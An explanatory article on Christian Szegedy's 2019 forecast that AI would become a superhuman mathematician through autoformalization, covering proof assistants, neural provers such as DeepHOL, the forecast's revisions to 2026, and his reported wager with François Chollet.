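# Predictions of a superhuman AI mathematician through autoformalization, and how they fared

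## Formal proof and machine provers in 2019

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics, as people write it, into a language in which a computer can check every step. Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, predicted in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade. He argued that the best chance of achieving this was to first build a superhuman mathematician, a system that learns to autoformalize and to prove theorems at the same time. His forecast started from tools that few mathematicians used at the time: programs that check proofs line by line, the libraries of theorems that people had built with them, and neural networks that had begun to find short proofs without help.

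### One statement, written twice

Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas and rely on readers to fill in what they leave out. They take basic definitions from textbooks, skip steps an expert would find obvious, and may use one symbol in two slightly different senses. This is called informal mathematics, however careful the proof. Formal mathematics spells everything out in an artificial language with a fixed grammar, so a program can check whether each step follows from the ones before it.

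Sphere packing gives a short example. In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the one greengrocers use for oranges, which fills about 74 percent. To prove anything about this, one first has to say what a packing is. Informally, it is a set of balls of radius 1 that do not overlap. Since its centre fixes each ball, one can also call it a set V of points, any two of which lie at least 2 apart. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, write the condition like this:

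```
!u v. u IN V /\ v IN V /\ dist(u,v) < &2 ==> u = v
```

The exclamation mark means "for all", the pair of slashes means "and", the arrow means "implies", and the ampersand marks the 2 as a real number rather than a whole number. In words, the statement is that for all points u and v, if both belong to V and the distance between them is less than 2, then they are the same point. The informal version requires different points to lie far apart, while the formal version requires points that lie close together to coincide. The two conditions are logically equivalent, but whoever wrote the formal version had to choose one.

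Mathematicians define the density of a packing as a limit, taken over larger and larger containers, but Hales and colleagues avoided the limit to keep their formal statement of Kepler's conjecture simple. Their theorem states that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a spherical container of radius r holds at most πr³/√18 + cr² centres. Since n balls of radius 1 take up about n/r³ of the container's volume, dividing the bound by r³ gives a density of about π/√18 + c/r at most, which approaches π/√18, or roughly 0.74, as r grows. A reader has to go through this calculation to see that the formal theorem is Kepler's conjecture. A program that checks proofs does not check whether a formal statement is a faithful translation, meaning one that has the same meaning as the informal original.

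### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The most relevant here are HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Lean. The user enters the statement to prove, which becomes the first goal, and then types commands called tactics. Each tactic either proves a goal or replaces it with simpler subgoals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

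*Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (Yang and Deng, 2019) illustrates the process with a proof that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) for whole numbers. The induction tactic splits this goal into two subgoals. The first is the case where a is zero, which simplification proves immediately. The second is the step from a to a + 1, in which the user may assume that the equation holds for a. Simplifying and then applying that assumption finishes the proof. Other tactics do far more work. Szegedy mentions some that pass the goal to a separate solver for propositional logic, and others that run heavy algebraic algorithms on polynomial identities.

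Programs of that size contain bugs, and a bug in a proof checker could let a false theorem through. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, trace the standard remedy to the computer scientist Robin Milner, who led the design of Edinburgh LCF in the 1970s. In Milner's design, a theorem is a special type of data object, and only one small part of the program, the kernel, can create objects of that type. The kernel contains one function for each basic rule of logic. For example, one function takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". A tactic can be long and complex, but it can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions. A faulty tactic may therefore fail or produce a true theorem that nobody wanted, but it cannot produce a false one.

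The kernel of HOL Light has ten rules of inference, three axioms and about 400 lines of code, so it is small enough for specialists to review repeatedly. They have also formally proved the kernel's correctness. Hales and colleagues consider a proof in this system orders of magnitude more reliable than one checked by ordinary peer review.

For machine provers, the important consequence is that the origin of a proof stops mattering. Suppose a program makes a thousand attempts at a proof and one of them is right. If the proofs were informal, the program would be useless, because an expert would have to read all thousand. A kernel can reject the 999 failures using only computer time. *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019), a paper Szegedy co-authored, relied on this when it connected neural networks to HOL Light. Its software converts every proof the networks find back into HOL Light's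 own code and runs it through the kernel, so nobody has to trust the networks, the search or even the interface between the programs.

### How little was formal

A proof assistant's library is the collection of definitions and proved theorems that its users have entered and that later proofs can cite. Szegedy surveyed the main libraries in July 2019.

| Proof assistant | Theorems in its library, mid-2019 |
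|---|---|
| Coq (the CoqGym collection) | over 70,000 |
| Mizar | close to 60,000 |
| HOL Light, with the Kepler proof | about 30,000 |
| Isabelle | tens of thousands |
| Metamath | over 23,000 |
| HOL4 | about 10,000 |
| Lean | no significant library yet |

These counts overstate how much mathematics had been formalized. They include every minor lemma, and 10,519 of the 29,462 theorems that Bansal and colleagues extracted from HOL Light belong to the proof of the Kepler conjecture alone. Some of the theorems are not mathematics in the usual sense, since CoqGym, which Yang and Deng assembled from 123 projects, also covers computer hardware and programming languages. The rows cannot be added together, because the systems are incompatible and each library has to build its own basic arithmetic and algebra. Mizar's library had been growing since 1973, but Szegedy judged that only a minuscule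 part of mathematics was formal. He thought it highly unlikely that a significant part would become so in the coming decades without much more automation.

The Kepler conjecture shows why. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved it in 1998 with the help of long computer calculations, but after years of work the referees could not certify the proof completely. In January 2003 Hales announced a project to formalize it, and the full proof was published in 2006. The project's participants worked from a new version of the proof, with a different geometric construction that suited formalization better. They added 84 pages of further detail and corrected hundreds of small errors. The hardest of the computer calculations takes about 5,000 processor hours to verify, but the greater burden was human labour, which came to more than 20 person-years for this one theorem.

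### What a neural prover did

Automated provers are older than proof assistants. Traditional ones combine logical formulas by fixed rules until they find a contradiction or a proof, but the formulas soon become too many and too long to handle. The neural provers of 2019 instead worked the way a human uses a proof assistant. Given a goal, they picked a tactic and the earlier theorems it should use, then repeated the process on the resulting subgoals.

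DeepHOL, the prover that Bansal and colleagues built, had 41 tactics to choose from, and a neural network ranked them for each goal. Choosing which earlier theorems to use, known as premise selection, was harder, and it gets more difficult as the library grows. At an average step of a proof in CoqGym, more than 10,000 earlier facts are available. Szegedy (2020), in the lecture slides *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, shows a common design for premise selection. One network turns the goal into a list of numbers, a second does the same for a candidate theorem, and a third scores how useful the candidate looks for that goal. To keep the comparison with people fair and to rule out circular proofs, DeepHOL could use only theorems that came earlier in the library than the one it was trying to prove.

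DeepHOL then searched for a proof level by level. It applied the best-ranked tactics to each open goal until enough had worked or too many had failed, then moved on to the subgoals. It stopped when it had settled the original goal or reached a limit on time or on the number of subgoals. It treated identical subgoals reached by different routes as one. Otherwise, it could have spent its time rewriting an expression with some equation and then rewriting it back.

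An example in Szegedy's slides shows how much can depend on premise selection. It is a theorem from topology, roughly that if a set has some property locally, then the part of it lying in a suitable open set has the property too. The human proof in HOL Light's library takes more than twenty lines of tactics, while DeepHOL's consists of a single tactic and the names of five earlier facts. The slide is labeled "cherry picked", and results were usually more modest. ASTactic, the prover that Yang and Deng trained, proved 12.2 percent of the test theorems in CoqGym, all from projects it had not seen in training. Coq's built-in automation proved 4.9 percent, and ASTactic combined with traditional provers proved 30 percent. DeepHOL did considerably better on HOL Light's library, though the two tests are not comparable. Most of the proofs that such systems found were short.

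### Learning from success

ASTactic learned by imitation. Its network was trained on human proofs, cut into steps, to predict which tactic a person had used at each point. DeepHOL began in the same way and then went on to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. For a prover, the natural reward is for finishing a proof. The kernel checks proofs without human help or mistakes, so a prover can in principle keep training for as long as there are computers to run it and theorems to attempt.

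Practice of this kind had already worked well in board games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. It used self-play, training in which a system produces its own opponents or problems. AlphaZero started with random moves and played both sides of every game. Before each move it explored possible continuations, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. After each game, training moved the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result, and its choice of moves towards those the exploration had favoured. The improved network then played the next games. Because the opponent was always as strong as the player, the games stayed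 instructive at every stage. Within 24 hours the program was superhuman in all three games.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) had described the same kind of loop in more general terms and named it expert iteration. A slow search acts as the expert and a fast neural network as its apprentice. The search examines a position and finds a better move than the network would have made. The network then learns to imitate the search so that it can propose good moves instantly, and the next round of search starts from those proposals and gets further. The gain from one round can be large. In the board game Hex, a search with the apprentice's advice won 97 percent of its games against the same search without it. In mathematics, expert iteration means that a prover searches for proofs, trains on those it finds, and searches again.

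The transfer from games to theorem proving is imperfect. A game always ends with a result from which both sides can learn, whereas a prover learns very little from a failed search for a proof. Theorem proving also has no opponent, so a prover cannot generate its own challenges just by playing. Somebody has to supply statements that are worth proving and neither too easy nor too hard. In 2019 those statements came from formal libraries, which were small, and the rest of mathematics existed only informally.

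### Translation before 2019

Szegedy credits the idea of autoformalization to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and his 1961 talk on computer programs for checking mathematical proofs. That is generous, because in the passage that Harrison and colleagues reprint, McCarthy wants computers to check proofs that people have written for them, and doesn't mention translation. Hao Wang had come closer a year earlier, when he wanted to give a machine standard textbooks as outlines and have it fill in the gaps. In 1963 Paul Abrahams wrote a program meant to verify textbook proofs, but it handled only some theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, which is already close to formal. Donald Simon's 1990 doctoral thesis dealt with checking number theory proofs in natural language, and Claus Zinn's 2004 thesis dealt with understanding informal mathematical discourse. In Szegedy's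 judgement none of this led to anything even partly useful, and later researchers often cited Zinn's experience as a reason not to try.

Josef Urban took up the problem again in the early 2000s, starting on the formal side with machine learning for premise selection in large libraries. He and Cezary Kaliszyk then worked on translation itself. In 2017, *Automating Formalization by Statistical and Semantic Parsing of Mathematics*, by Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil, used about 22,000 pairs of informal and formal statements from the Kepler library. Their program learned to propose several formal readings of an informal sentence and discarded those that broke the rules of the formal language. An automated prover then tried to prove or refute the rest. In the group's first large test, the correct reading was among the 20 best guesses for about 40 percent of the sentences. They also suggested that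 translation and proving might improve each other in a cycle, two years before Szegedy based a forecast on a similar idea. Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018), in *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*, were, as far as they knew, the first to use neural networks for the task. Their best models correctly translated 65.73 percent of the test statements into the language of Mizar.

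Both sets of figures are for informal sentences that the researchers generated by program from the formal statements, rather than sentences written by mathematicians. The 2017 project deleted brackets and type labels and merged symbols, so that a plus sign might mean the addition of numbers or of vectors. Recovering information that a known procedure has removed is much easier than reading a textbook. The Kepler project offered only a few hundred examples of real mathematical prose matched with its formal counterpart.

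## What was predicted, by whom and for what date

Szegedy dated the long first draft of his paper July 2019, and a shorter version appeared in a conference volume in July 2020. In 2019 his date was about 2029. He later brought it forward to 2026, and by then his claim had changed too. People often combine the two forecasts and say that in 2019 he predicted a superhuman mathematician by 2026.

### The draft of July 2019

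Szegedy made his boldest prediction in his introduction, where he argued that "in the next decade, we will see machines to surpass humans in general reasoning". He set other thresholds and dates elsewhere in the draft.

| Part of the draft | What machines would achieve | When |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Formalizing as well as a well-versed human mathematician | "the not too far future" |
| Introduction | Surpassing humans in general reasoning, with a superhuman mathematician first | the next decade |
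| Implications | Human or superhuman problem solving | "very soon after" autoformalization succeeds |
| Feasibility | Human-level formalization and reasoning | the coming years |
| Conclusion | A human-level engine for mathematical reasoning, which "could lead to" a superhuman mathematician | the next decade |

Szegedy made different predictions in the introduction and the conclusion, both with a deadline of 2029. If machines by then prove theorems only about as well as a good professional mathematician, the prediction in the conclusion will have come true but the one in the introduction will not. In the introduction, he predicted that machines would reason better than people, and about more than mathematics. He regarded any reasoning from precise premises as mathematical, so he saw only a short step from a superhuman mathematician to superhuman general reasoning. Someone who doubts that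 step could accept the prediction in the conclusion and still reject the one in the introduction.

Szegedy also predicted that autoformalization would work first, by which he meant a system that could translate and verify "significant portions of mathematics" without help. Such a system would start by checking old and new papers and making mathematical content easier to search. Problem solving at a human or superhuman level would follow very soon afterwards. This order can be tested separately from the date, because machines might reach the predicted level on time without first learning to translate.

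Szegedy came closest to setting a test for the superhuman mathematician in the introduction, where he asked whether an AI agent would ever learn to reason as well as the best humans in the world in most established domains of mathematics. This standard is demanding mainly because it is so broad. Szegedy pointed out that human mathematicians study for years to become experts in a few areas, each with its own style of proof and its own intuitions. To convince him, a system would have to be able to learn to reason in virtually any area. He did not count a system engineered for strong results in one area as a general reasoner.

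He was less clear about whether the machine should choose its own problems. In one passage he wrote that a general reasoning system should be able to discover new mathematical domains when they are needed. In another he expected human mathematicians to stop solving puzzles and instead pose interesting questions and give the system high-level guidance. Under the second description, people still decide what is worth proving, and the machine is superhuman only at proving it. Many mathematicians would say that finding the right question is the larger part of their work, so they could deny that such a machine fulfilled the forecast.

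Szegedy's ten-year forecast was short by the standards of 2019. He conceded that many people expected human-level general reasoning to take decades or even centuries, and cited a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median estimate in that survey for a machine that could both find and prove theorems worthy of the top mathematical journals was a little over 40 years. The mathematician Michael Harris collected older forecasts of human-level AI in *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, an instalment of his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. Half of the AI researchers in a 2014 survey thought that human-level general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. John McCarthy, speaking on a panel in 1984, gave a range of 5 to 500 years, which was too wide to be proved wrong before 2484. Szegedy's forecast is interesting largely because it was much easier to prove wrong.

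### The published version of 2020

Szegedy became more cautious over the following year. In his 2019 abstract, he suggested that autoformalization might be "the most promising path" to general-purpose mathematical reasoning and offered a realistic way to match the formalizing skills of trained mathematicians before long. In the published abstract, he called autoformalization "a promising path" and outlined a realistic route towards the same kind of reasoning, but did not say how long it would take. His slides for the conference talk on 29 July 2020 have no target date either.

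The later version of the conclusion keeps the date but makes a weaker claim. The draft says autoformalization "enables" people to build, within ten years, an engine that reasons about mathematics as well as humans do. In the sentence as Silicon Reckoner quotes it, autoformalization "could enable" one. The draft can be read as a commitment that the engine will exist by about 2029 if autoformalization works. The later wording is compatible with almost any outcome, since a technology could have enabled something that nobody built. Harris also asked which humans the engine was supposed to equal, and assumed that Szegedy meant winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

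The draft, especially its introduction, is therefore the only basis for holding Szegedy to a firm prediction. The one-year difference between the versions matters much less, because a phrase like "the next decade" is too imprecise to distinguish July 2029, ten years from the draft, from July 2030, ten years from publication.

### Dates from others in the field

Markus Rabe worked with Szegedy at Google, and the two published *Towards the Automatic Mathematician* in 2021. The short paper surveys what neural networks could by then do in mathematics, such as predicting single proof steps, relevant premises and useful conjectures, and the main difficulties that remained. In the abstract, they described an automatic mathematician as their research group's vision but gave no year for it, although Szegedy had published his ten-year forecast the summer before.

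Josef Urban, who had worked on translation for longer than either of them, did give dates, but for different achievements. In a talk in Paris in 2014, he offered to bet that within 20 years programs would prove 80 percent of the main theorems in Mizar's library and the Kepler project on their own, up from about 40 percent at the time. He also offered to bet that within 25 years they would read half of the main statements in master's-level textbooks and give them the correct formal meaning. These bets are far easier to settle than Szegedy's forecast, because one can count theorems in a fixed library. They are also far more modest, since Urban allowed until 2039 for programs to understand half of the main statements in textbooks without proving any of them, while Szegedy expected machines to surpass the best human mathematicians by 2029.

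Among the researchers who developed autoformalization, Szegedy appears to be the only one who named a year for a superhuman mathematician. Cezary Kaliszyk, Urban's long-time collaborator, and Yuhuai Wu, who later worked with Szegedy on translation by large language models, do not seem to have put a date on a comparable claim. Szegedy's date was not a consensus, even among the few researchers who shared his enthusiasm for the method.

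### From 2029 to 2026

In July 2023, Siobhan Roberts reported in The New York Times that Szegedy had changed his target date to 2026 in the previous year, 2022. But the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判：两千年英雄史彻底落幕* (2026) that he made the change in 2024, and that his first target was 2029.

The New York Times must be closer to the truth, since it reported Szegedy's change of date in the summer of 2023, while 新智元 places the change in 2024. He probably repeated the new date in a public exchange in 2024, which 新智元 mistook for the original announcement. The outlet describes a reply he received then, which fits this reading.

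Szegedy had given 2026 as his date well before OpenAI released o1, the first widely known natural-language reasoning model, in September 2024. He therefore cannot have based that date on watching such models improve.

The revision also changed what Szegedy was predicting. In the conclusion he wrote in 2019, he expected a human-level engine within the decade and left a superhuman one as a possibility. Now he expected the superhuman one, and sooner. The new claim was also narrower than the one in the 2019 introduction, because it concerned only mathematics rather than general reasoning. Both news reports describe a single target whose date moved three years earlier, and Szegedy seems to have treated it that way himself. He could consistently have kept both dates, with a superhuman mathematician in 2026 and superhuman general reasoning by 2029, since he had always wanted the mathematician to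 come first.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the claims made for AI, replied to Szegedy in the 2024 exchange. According to 新智元, Marcus said only that he was less optimistic.

In a 2022 open letter to Elon Musk, Marcus had already listed five things that he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. The fifth was to translate "arbitrary proofs" from published mathematics into a form that a computer could verify, which is autoformalization. Szegedy had first expected AI to be well beyond that by the same year.

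The two forecasts could nevertheless both be right. Szegedy's definition of autoformalization requires a system to translate significant portions of mathematics, whereas Marcus wrote of arbitrary proofs. A system that translated nine out of ten published proofs would meet Szegedy's definition, but its failure on the tenth would be consistent with Marcus's forecast. Marcus's forecast also does not cover whether machines can find new proofs, so a superhuman mathematician that reasons in ordinary language would not refute it.

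Somebody turned the forecast into a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. The market, *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, has stood at 82 percent in favour of AI and against Marcus. Its creator announced in advance that the creator, not Marcus, would judge the outcome, and noted that "in 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year. Szegedy's wager has no such published rules.

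### The wager with Chollet

In February 2024, Szegedy discussed a bet with François Chollet and others on the social network X. Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, was betting against a programme he had helped to start. In 2016 he, Szegedy, Urban and three others had written the DeepMath paper, which Szegedy describes as the first attempt to apply deep learning to premise selection in Mizar's library. Szegedy also thanked Chollet in both the 2019 and published versions of his autoformalization paper, as one of the close collaborators who had contributed to its goals.

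According to 新智元, the two men discussed a bet, with Szegedy predicting that a superhuman AI mathematician would appear before June 2026. The article does not state how much was at stake, who would judge, what a machine would have to do to qualify, or whether the men ever agreed on terms.

Better evidence that Szegedy and Chollet did make a bet comes from *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck from 4 May 2026, with Szegedy as the guest. The hosts' notes refer to "his bet with François Chollet" that AI would reach the level of a superhuman mathematician by 2026. The hosts would probably not have written this, or named the episode after the bet, if Szegedy had told them there wasn't one. The notes don't mention stakes or a judge either, and their "by 2026" is less precise than a June deadline.

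By the time of the episode, Szegedy had left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for Math Inc, which builds an autoformalization system, so he had a commercial interest in the method as well as a bet on the result. Even so, with less than a month to go, the conversation moved from the wager to what was still missing, which the hosts' timeline lists as better verification and a much larger library of formal mathematics. This suggests Szegedy did not think he had already won.

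June 2026 came without a public verdict on Szegedy's prediction. Whether he could claim to have been right depends almost entirely on what counts as a superhuman mathematician, which the prediction did not define. In May 2026 OpenAI refuted the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. If a superhuman mathematician is a machine that settles a famous question people had failed to settle, that result came in time. But it falls well short of Szegedy's own 2019 standard, which requires the level of the best humans in most established domains, because it is one refutation in one area.

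That summer, mathematicians who were impressed by AI still spoke of the superhuman mathematician as something yet to come. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of formal proof, called this "very exciting". Fortune (2026) paraphrased him as saying it showed that language models had the potential to "eventually reach" the "supermathematician" of Szegedy's forecast. The magazine dated the forecast to about half a decade earlier, although it was seven years old, and did not mention that the forecast's revised deadline had passed a few weeks before.

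The most striking results of the year, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, also came after the deadline. A three-month delay is enough to lose the wager, although the same results are almost three years early for the 2019 forecast.

Neither Szegedy nor Chollet seems to have declared the bet won or lost. In October 2026 Szegedy published a long essay on the future of mathematics. He compared the current state of AI in mathematics to the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted 12 seconds, and warned readers not to bet against the aeroplane. 新智元's report on the essay mentioned the bet and its deadline, then reviewed the year's results. It did not name a winner and noted only that all the results had come before 2029.

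## The argument that translation was the bottleneck

In the 2019 draft, Szegedy conceded that proving theorems was hard enough already, and that a purely formal prover would be simpler to build than one that also had to read English. He still made translation central to his forecast because he thought a prover without it would lack problems to learn from.

### Why a formal prover would need human texts

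Nearly all mathematics exists only as text, and the formal libraries of 2019 held a tiny part of it. Szegedy saw three problems with building a prover that ignored the textbooks, although such a machine could in principle generate endless theorems from the rules of logic and a few axioms. It would have too few formal statements to practise on, and its developers would have too few to test it with. If it made up its own definitions instead, it would produce "alien mathematics" that people could hardly decipher. And anybody who wanted to use it in a new field would have to formalize that field by hand first.

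The shortage of problems is the most serious of these. Having to formalize each new field by hand would make the machine less useful, but it could still be superhuman in the fields that people had already formalized. Alien definitions would matter little when the question came from people. Szegedy mentions the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will always reach 1. If a machine found a formal proof, the kernel would confirm it, however strange the concepts used along the way. But a machine would have to practise on many easier problems before it could prove something that hard, and in 2019 people had to write those problems down formally.

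A machine could also invent its own exercises, since true statements are easy to generate. But a prover rewarded for every new theorem might prove that 17 + 25 = 42, then that 17 + 26 = 43, and continue that way forever. To explore usefully, it would need a measure of which theorems are interesting. Szegedy allowed that a purely formal system might work if somebody found a concise and well-defined measure, but he knew of none. He pointed out that results that seemed interesting a century ago can look trivial today, and that it is hard to tell whether an area of mathematics will ever have applications. He therefore called the whole of human mathematics, whose theorems mathematicians had already selected as interesting, the "safest option" for training and testing.

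Szegedy's last premise was that a machine could learn to translate and to prove more easily together than separately. A textbook proof may omit the steps showing that a series converges. If the prover can supply only two or three missing steps, most translated proofs will fail at the first longer gap. A stronger prover fills larger gaps, so more textbook proofs pass the kernel and become training material. A better translator gives the prover more statements to attempt. Szegedy expected the two to improve each other, but he had no experiment that showed it. He also recognised that a system that accepted its own mistranslations would learn to make more of them.

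### Mathematics without self-play

Szegedy ruled out repeating AlphaZero's self-play approach in mathematics, although he cited AlphaZero so prominently that readers could easily mistake his forecast for such a plan. He wrote on one of his 2020 slides, "Math cannot be done via self-play unless the interestingness problem is solved".

In *MathZero, the Classification Problem, and Set-Theoretic Type Theory*, McAllester (2020) asked what the rules and objective of a mathematics game would be. The rules would be a formal language, which most of the paper describes. The objective would be classification: given a kind of object, list all the examples, counting two as the same if they have the same structure. Two finite sets have the same structure whenever they have equally many elements, so classifying finite sets produces the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A machine with this objective would have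 a reason to discover the natural numbers without reading about them. However, the objective applies only once somebody has chosen a concept to classify, and a machine could define endless concepts that nobody cares about. McAllester reduced the question of which theorems are interesting to the question of which concepts are, and did not train a system to test the idea.

The idea of mathematics as a game has persisted. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) presents it as an alternative to learning from human examples, again with AlphaZero as the model to follow. Some later provers generate their own problems.

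Interestingness has also proved easier to measure than Szegedy feared. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a method in which a language model devises the measures. In elementary number theory and finite field theory, these measures guided a program to worthwhile concepts significantly better than measures people had fixed in advance.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied which theorems mathematicians single out. One of his tests used Mathlib, the main library of Lean, whose contributors had marked 3,205 theorems as main results. Gangloff tried to predict these from features such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof and the range of fields the proof draws on. Given one marked and one unmarked theorem from the same field, his model ranked the marked one higher 78 percent of the time, compared with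 50 percent for guessing. Adding how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions. The contributors, the compilers of lists of famous theorems and the people who name theorems also largely agreed. A single set of weights kept 91 to 99 percent of the predictive signal for each group.

Gangloff's finding weakens one of Szegedy's reasons. Szegedy had called interestingness highly contextual and "in the eye of the beholder", but Gangloff found that much of it is shared and visible as soon as somebody has proved the theorem. This does not show that self-play would work, because Gangloff's model learned from human choices and ranked only theorems that somebody had already thought worth adding to a library. How well it would pick out the few good theorems among millions of dull ones generated by a machine remains unknown. Gangloff also writes that models do not yet explore mathematics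 without a fixed objective.

### Where the comparison with AlphaZero fails

Szegedy saw in AlphaZero how much a neural network could learn when combined with search. Its success at Go impressed him most, because strong players look dozens of moves ahead and need about ten years of study to reach a professional level. AlphaZero surpassed them with a network of fewer than 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. He thought the same kind of search could guide proofs, but listed four ways in which mathematics is harder.

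Two of the obstacles to training a prover were the lack of an opponent and the scarcity of rewards. Without an opponent, someone else has to order the problems by difficulty. Rewards are scarce because a prover learns very little from failure.

Theorem proving also involved far more possible moves than Go. A Go board has a fixed 361 points. A prover working in HOL Light could choose from more than 20,000 earlier theorems, and each new theorem added to the choice. A tactic that takes two of these theorems had about 200 million possible inputs.

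Mathematics is far more diverse than any game. Go players all need roughly the same knowledge because they must be able to respond to any opponent, but an expert in number theory can know almost nothing about topology. Szegedy suspected that discovering the skills for all of interesting mathematics and compressing them into one system "might be much harder, if not impossible".

Translation would help with only some of these difficulties. Textbooks contain problems roughly in order of difficulty, which would replace the missing opponent, and the many easy ones would make success less rare. But each translated theorem would give a prover more moves to consider, and it would have to learn new skills for each translated field. Szegedy's remedy for the shortage of data would therefore have made two of his four difficulties worse. He suggested ways to deal with them, such as having many specialized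 programs share one library, but had no results.

### What DeepHOL's success rates measured

Szegedy's own group produced the most direct evidence that machines could learn to prove theorems. The table compares the results in the group's papers from spring 2019 with those on his slides a year later.

| How the prover learned | Spring 2019 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human proofs | 32.65% | 50% |
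| Reinforcement learning without human proofs | 36.55% | 56% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 38.9% | 60% |
| All theorems proved at any stage of reinforcement learning | not comparable | 70% |

Each figure is the share of 3,225 theorems from HOL Light's analysis library that the prover could prove. The researchers had kept these theorems out of its training set, and they gave it each statement in formal language. Bansal and colleagues found that HOL Light's built-in automatic prover proved 6.1 percent on its own. The 70 percent counts every theorem proved by at least one of many successive versions of the network, and no single version reached it.

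The second row bears most directly on Szegedy's argument. In April 2019 his group reported that DeepHOL learned less well if it started without human proofs. A month later, *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Loos et al., 2019) showed that the main problem was a lack of exploration. An untrained network picks useless theorems to cite, so it finds few proofs and has little to learn from. The new version, DeepHOL-Zero, also tried theorems that shared symbols with the goal, with extra weight for rare symbols and some random variation. Irrelevant theorems seldom did harm, and the program removed them from each finished proof before training on that proof.

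These changes roughly doubled the success rate. A network that started from random choices eventually proved 18 percent of the test theorems. Using similarity once, to find the first batch of proofs, raised this to 31 percent, and using it throughout raised it to 34 percent. Learning from failed tactics as well raised it to almost 37 percent, higher than imitation achieved. In a later version of the experiment, one training run took five days and more than 25 years of processor time.

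DeepHOL-Zero learned without human proofs, but it still trained on about 10,200 statements that people had formalized. Szegedy acknowledged this and added that the method needs many of the statements to have short proofs. The result supports his claim about data and makes it more precise. If a prover can find its own proofs, it mainly needs statements from textbooks, and these are easier to translate than whole proofs.

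The percentages are a poor guide to how close the provers were to a human mathematician. Most of the proofs they found were short, as Szegedy said. Short proofs were possible because the people who built the library had already split long arguments into small lemmas. A prover with a 60 percent success rate could prove the next lemma in a sequence planned by people six times in ten. A research problem comes with no such sequence, and finding the right lemmas is much of the work. Bansal and colleagues had tried to help DeepHOL learn longer proofs by letting it practise on the intermediate goals inside human proofs. Trained this way, it proved 19.5 percent of the training theorems, compared with 55.7 percent for the ordinary method.

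DeepHOL also could not write its own formulas, but many proofs need a new object or a cleverly chosen induction hypothesis. Szegedy gave the example of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, a basic theorem about polynomial equations, whose simplest proof depends on an inspired substitution. He expected neural networks to learn to generate such formulas, since they could already generate realistic faces and new chemical compounds.

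### From the evidence to ten years

Szegedy closed his case with eleven reasons to expect success in the coming years.

| Reason | Where researchers had shown it |
|---|---|
| Search guided by neural networks | Board games |
| Deep learning for choosing premises and guiding proofs | Theorem proving |
| Learning to prove without human proofs | Theorem proving |
| Networks that read formulas as graphs | Several fields, including theorem proving |
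| Learning to translate from very few paired examples | Images and natural languages |
| Treating whatever an attempt achieved as if it had been the goal | Robotics |
| Large language models | Translation and reading tests |
| Networks that generate new material | Images and drug discovery |
| Specialized programs that share a library | A proposal, with some theory behind it |
| Automatic design of neural networks | Deep learning in general |
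| More and cheaper computing power | Hardware and software |

Only three of these are results in theorem proving, and none is in translating mathematics. Szegedy had the least evidence for the step he considered essential. Elsewhere in the draft he praised Urban and Kaliszyk's work on translation, but their experiments had used program-generated sentences. For real mathematical prose, he relied on progress with ordinary language, where programs had matched or nearly matched people on SQuAD 1.0, a test in which each answer appears in a short passage. Finding a phrase in a passage is much easier than noticing that a paper uses one word in two senses, or that it relies on a textbook definition without saying so. Szegedy described both difficulties himself, and wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how much matched text a system would need before it could improve on its own.

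The evidence on proving was better, but the prediction still went far beyond it. Between spring 2019 and July 2020, imitation learning improved from about 33 to 50 percent. Szegedy credited networks that represented formulas as graphs with a 40 percent relative gain, so much of the improvement came from a better network. Reinforcement learning then added about ten points. These results were a reasonable basis for expecting provers to improve further as networks did, but they did not show that provers would progress from short proofs to long ones. For that, Szegedy cited an experiment by Zsolt Zombori and colleagues in which a system produced proofs of several thousand steps without error. He noted that the setting was limited and that the experiment had needed a careful schedule of artificial exercises.

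Computing power was growing fast enough to make large gains plausible. By the rough estimates on Szegedy's slides, the computing used to train a leading network rose about a million-fold from 2012 to 2020, from AlexNet, which recognised images, to the language model GPT-3. But he did not estimate how much computing a superhuman mathematician would need, or how proof success depended on it. He offered no calculation for the ten-year forecast, which was a judgement about the pace of deep learning as a whole. He could not have obtained the date by extending DeepHOL's results, because even a prover that scored 100 percent on that test would have mastered only the small steps in one library of known mathematics.

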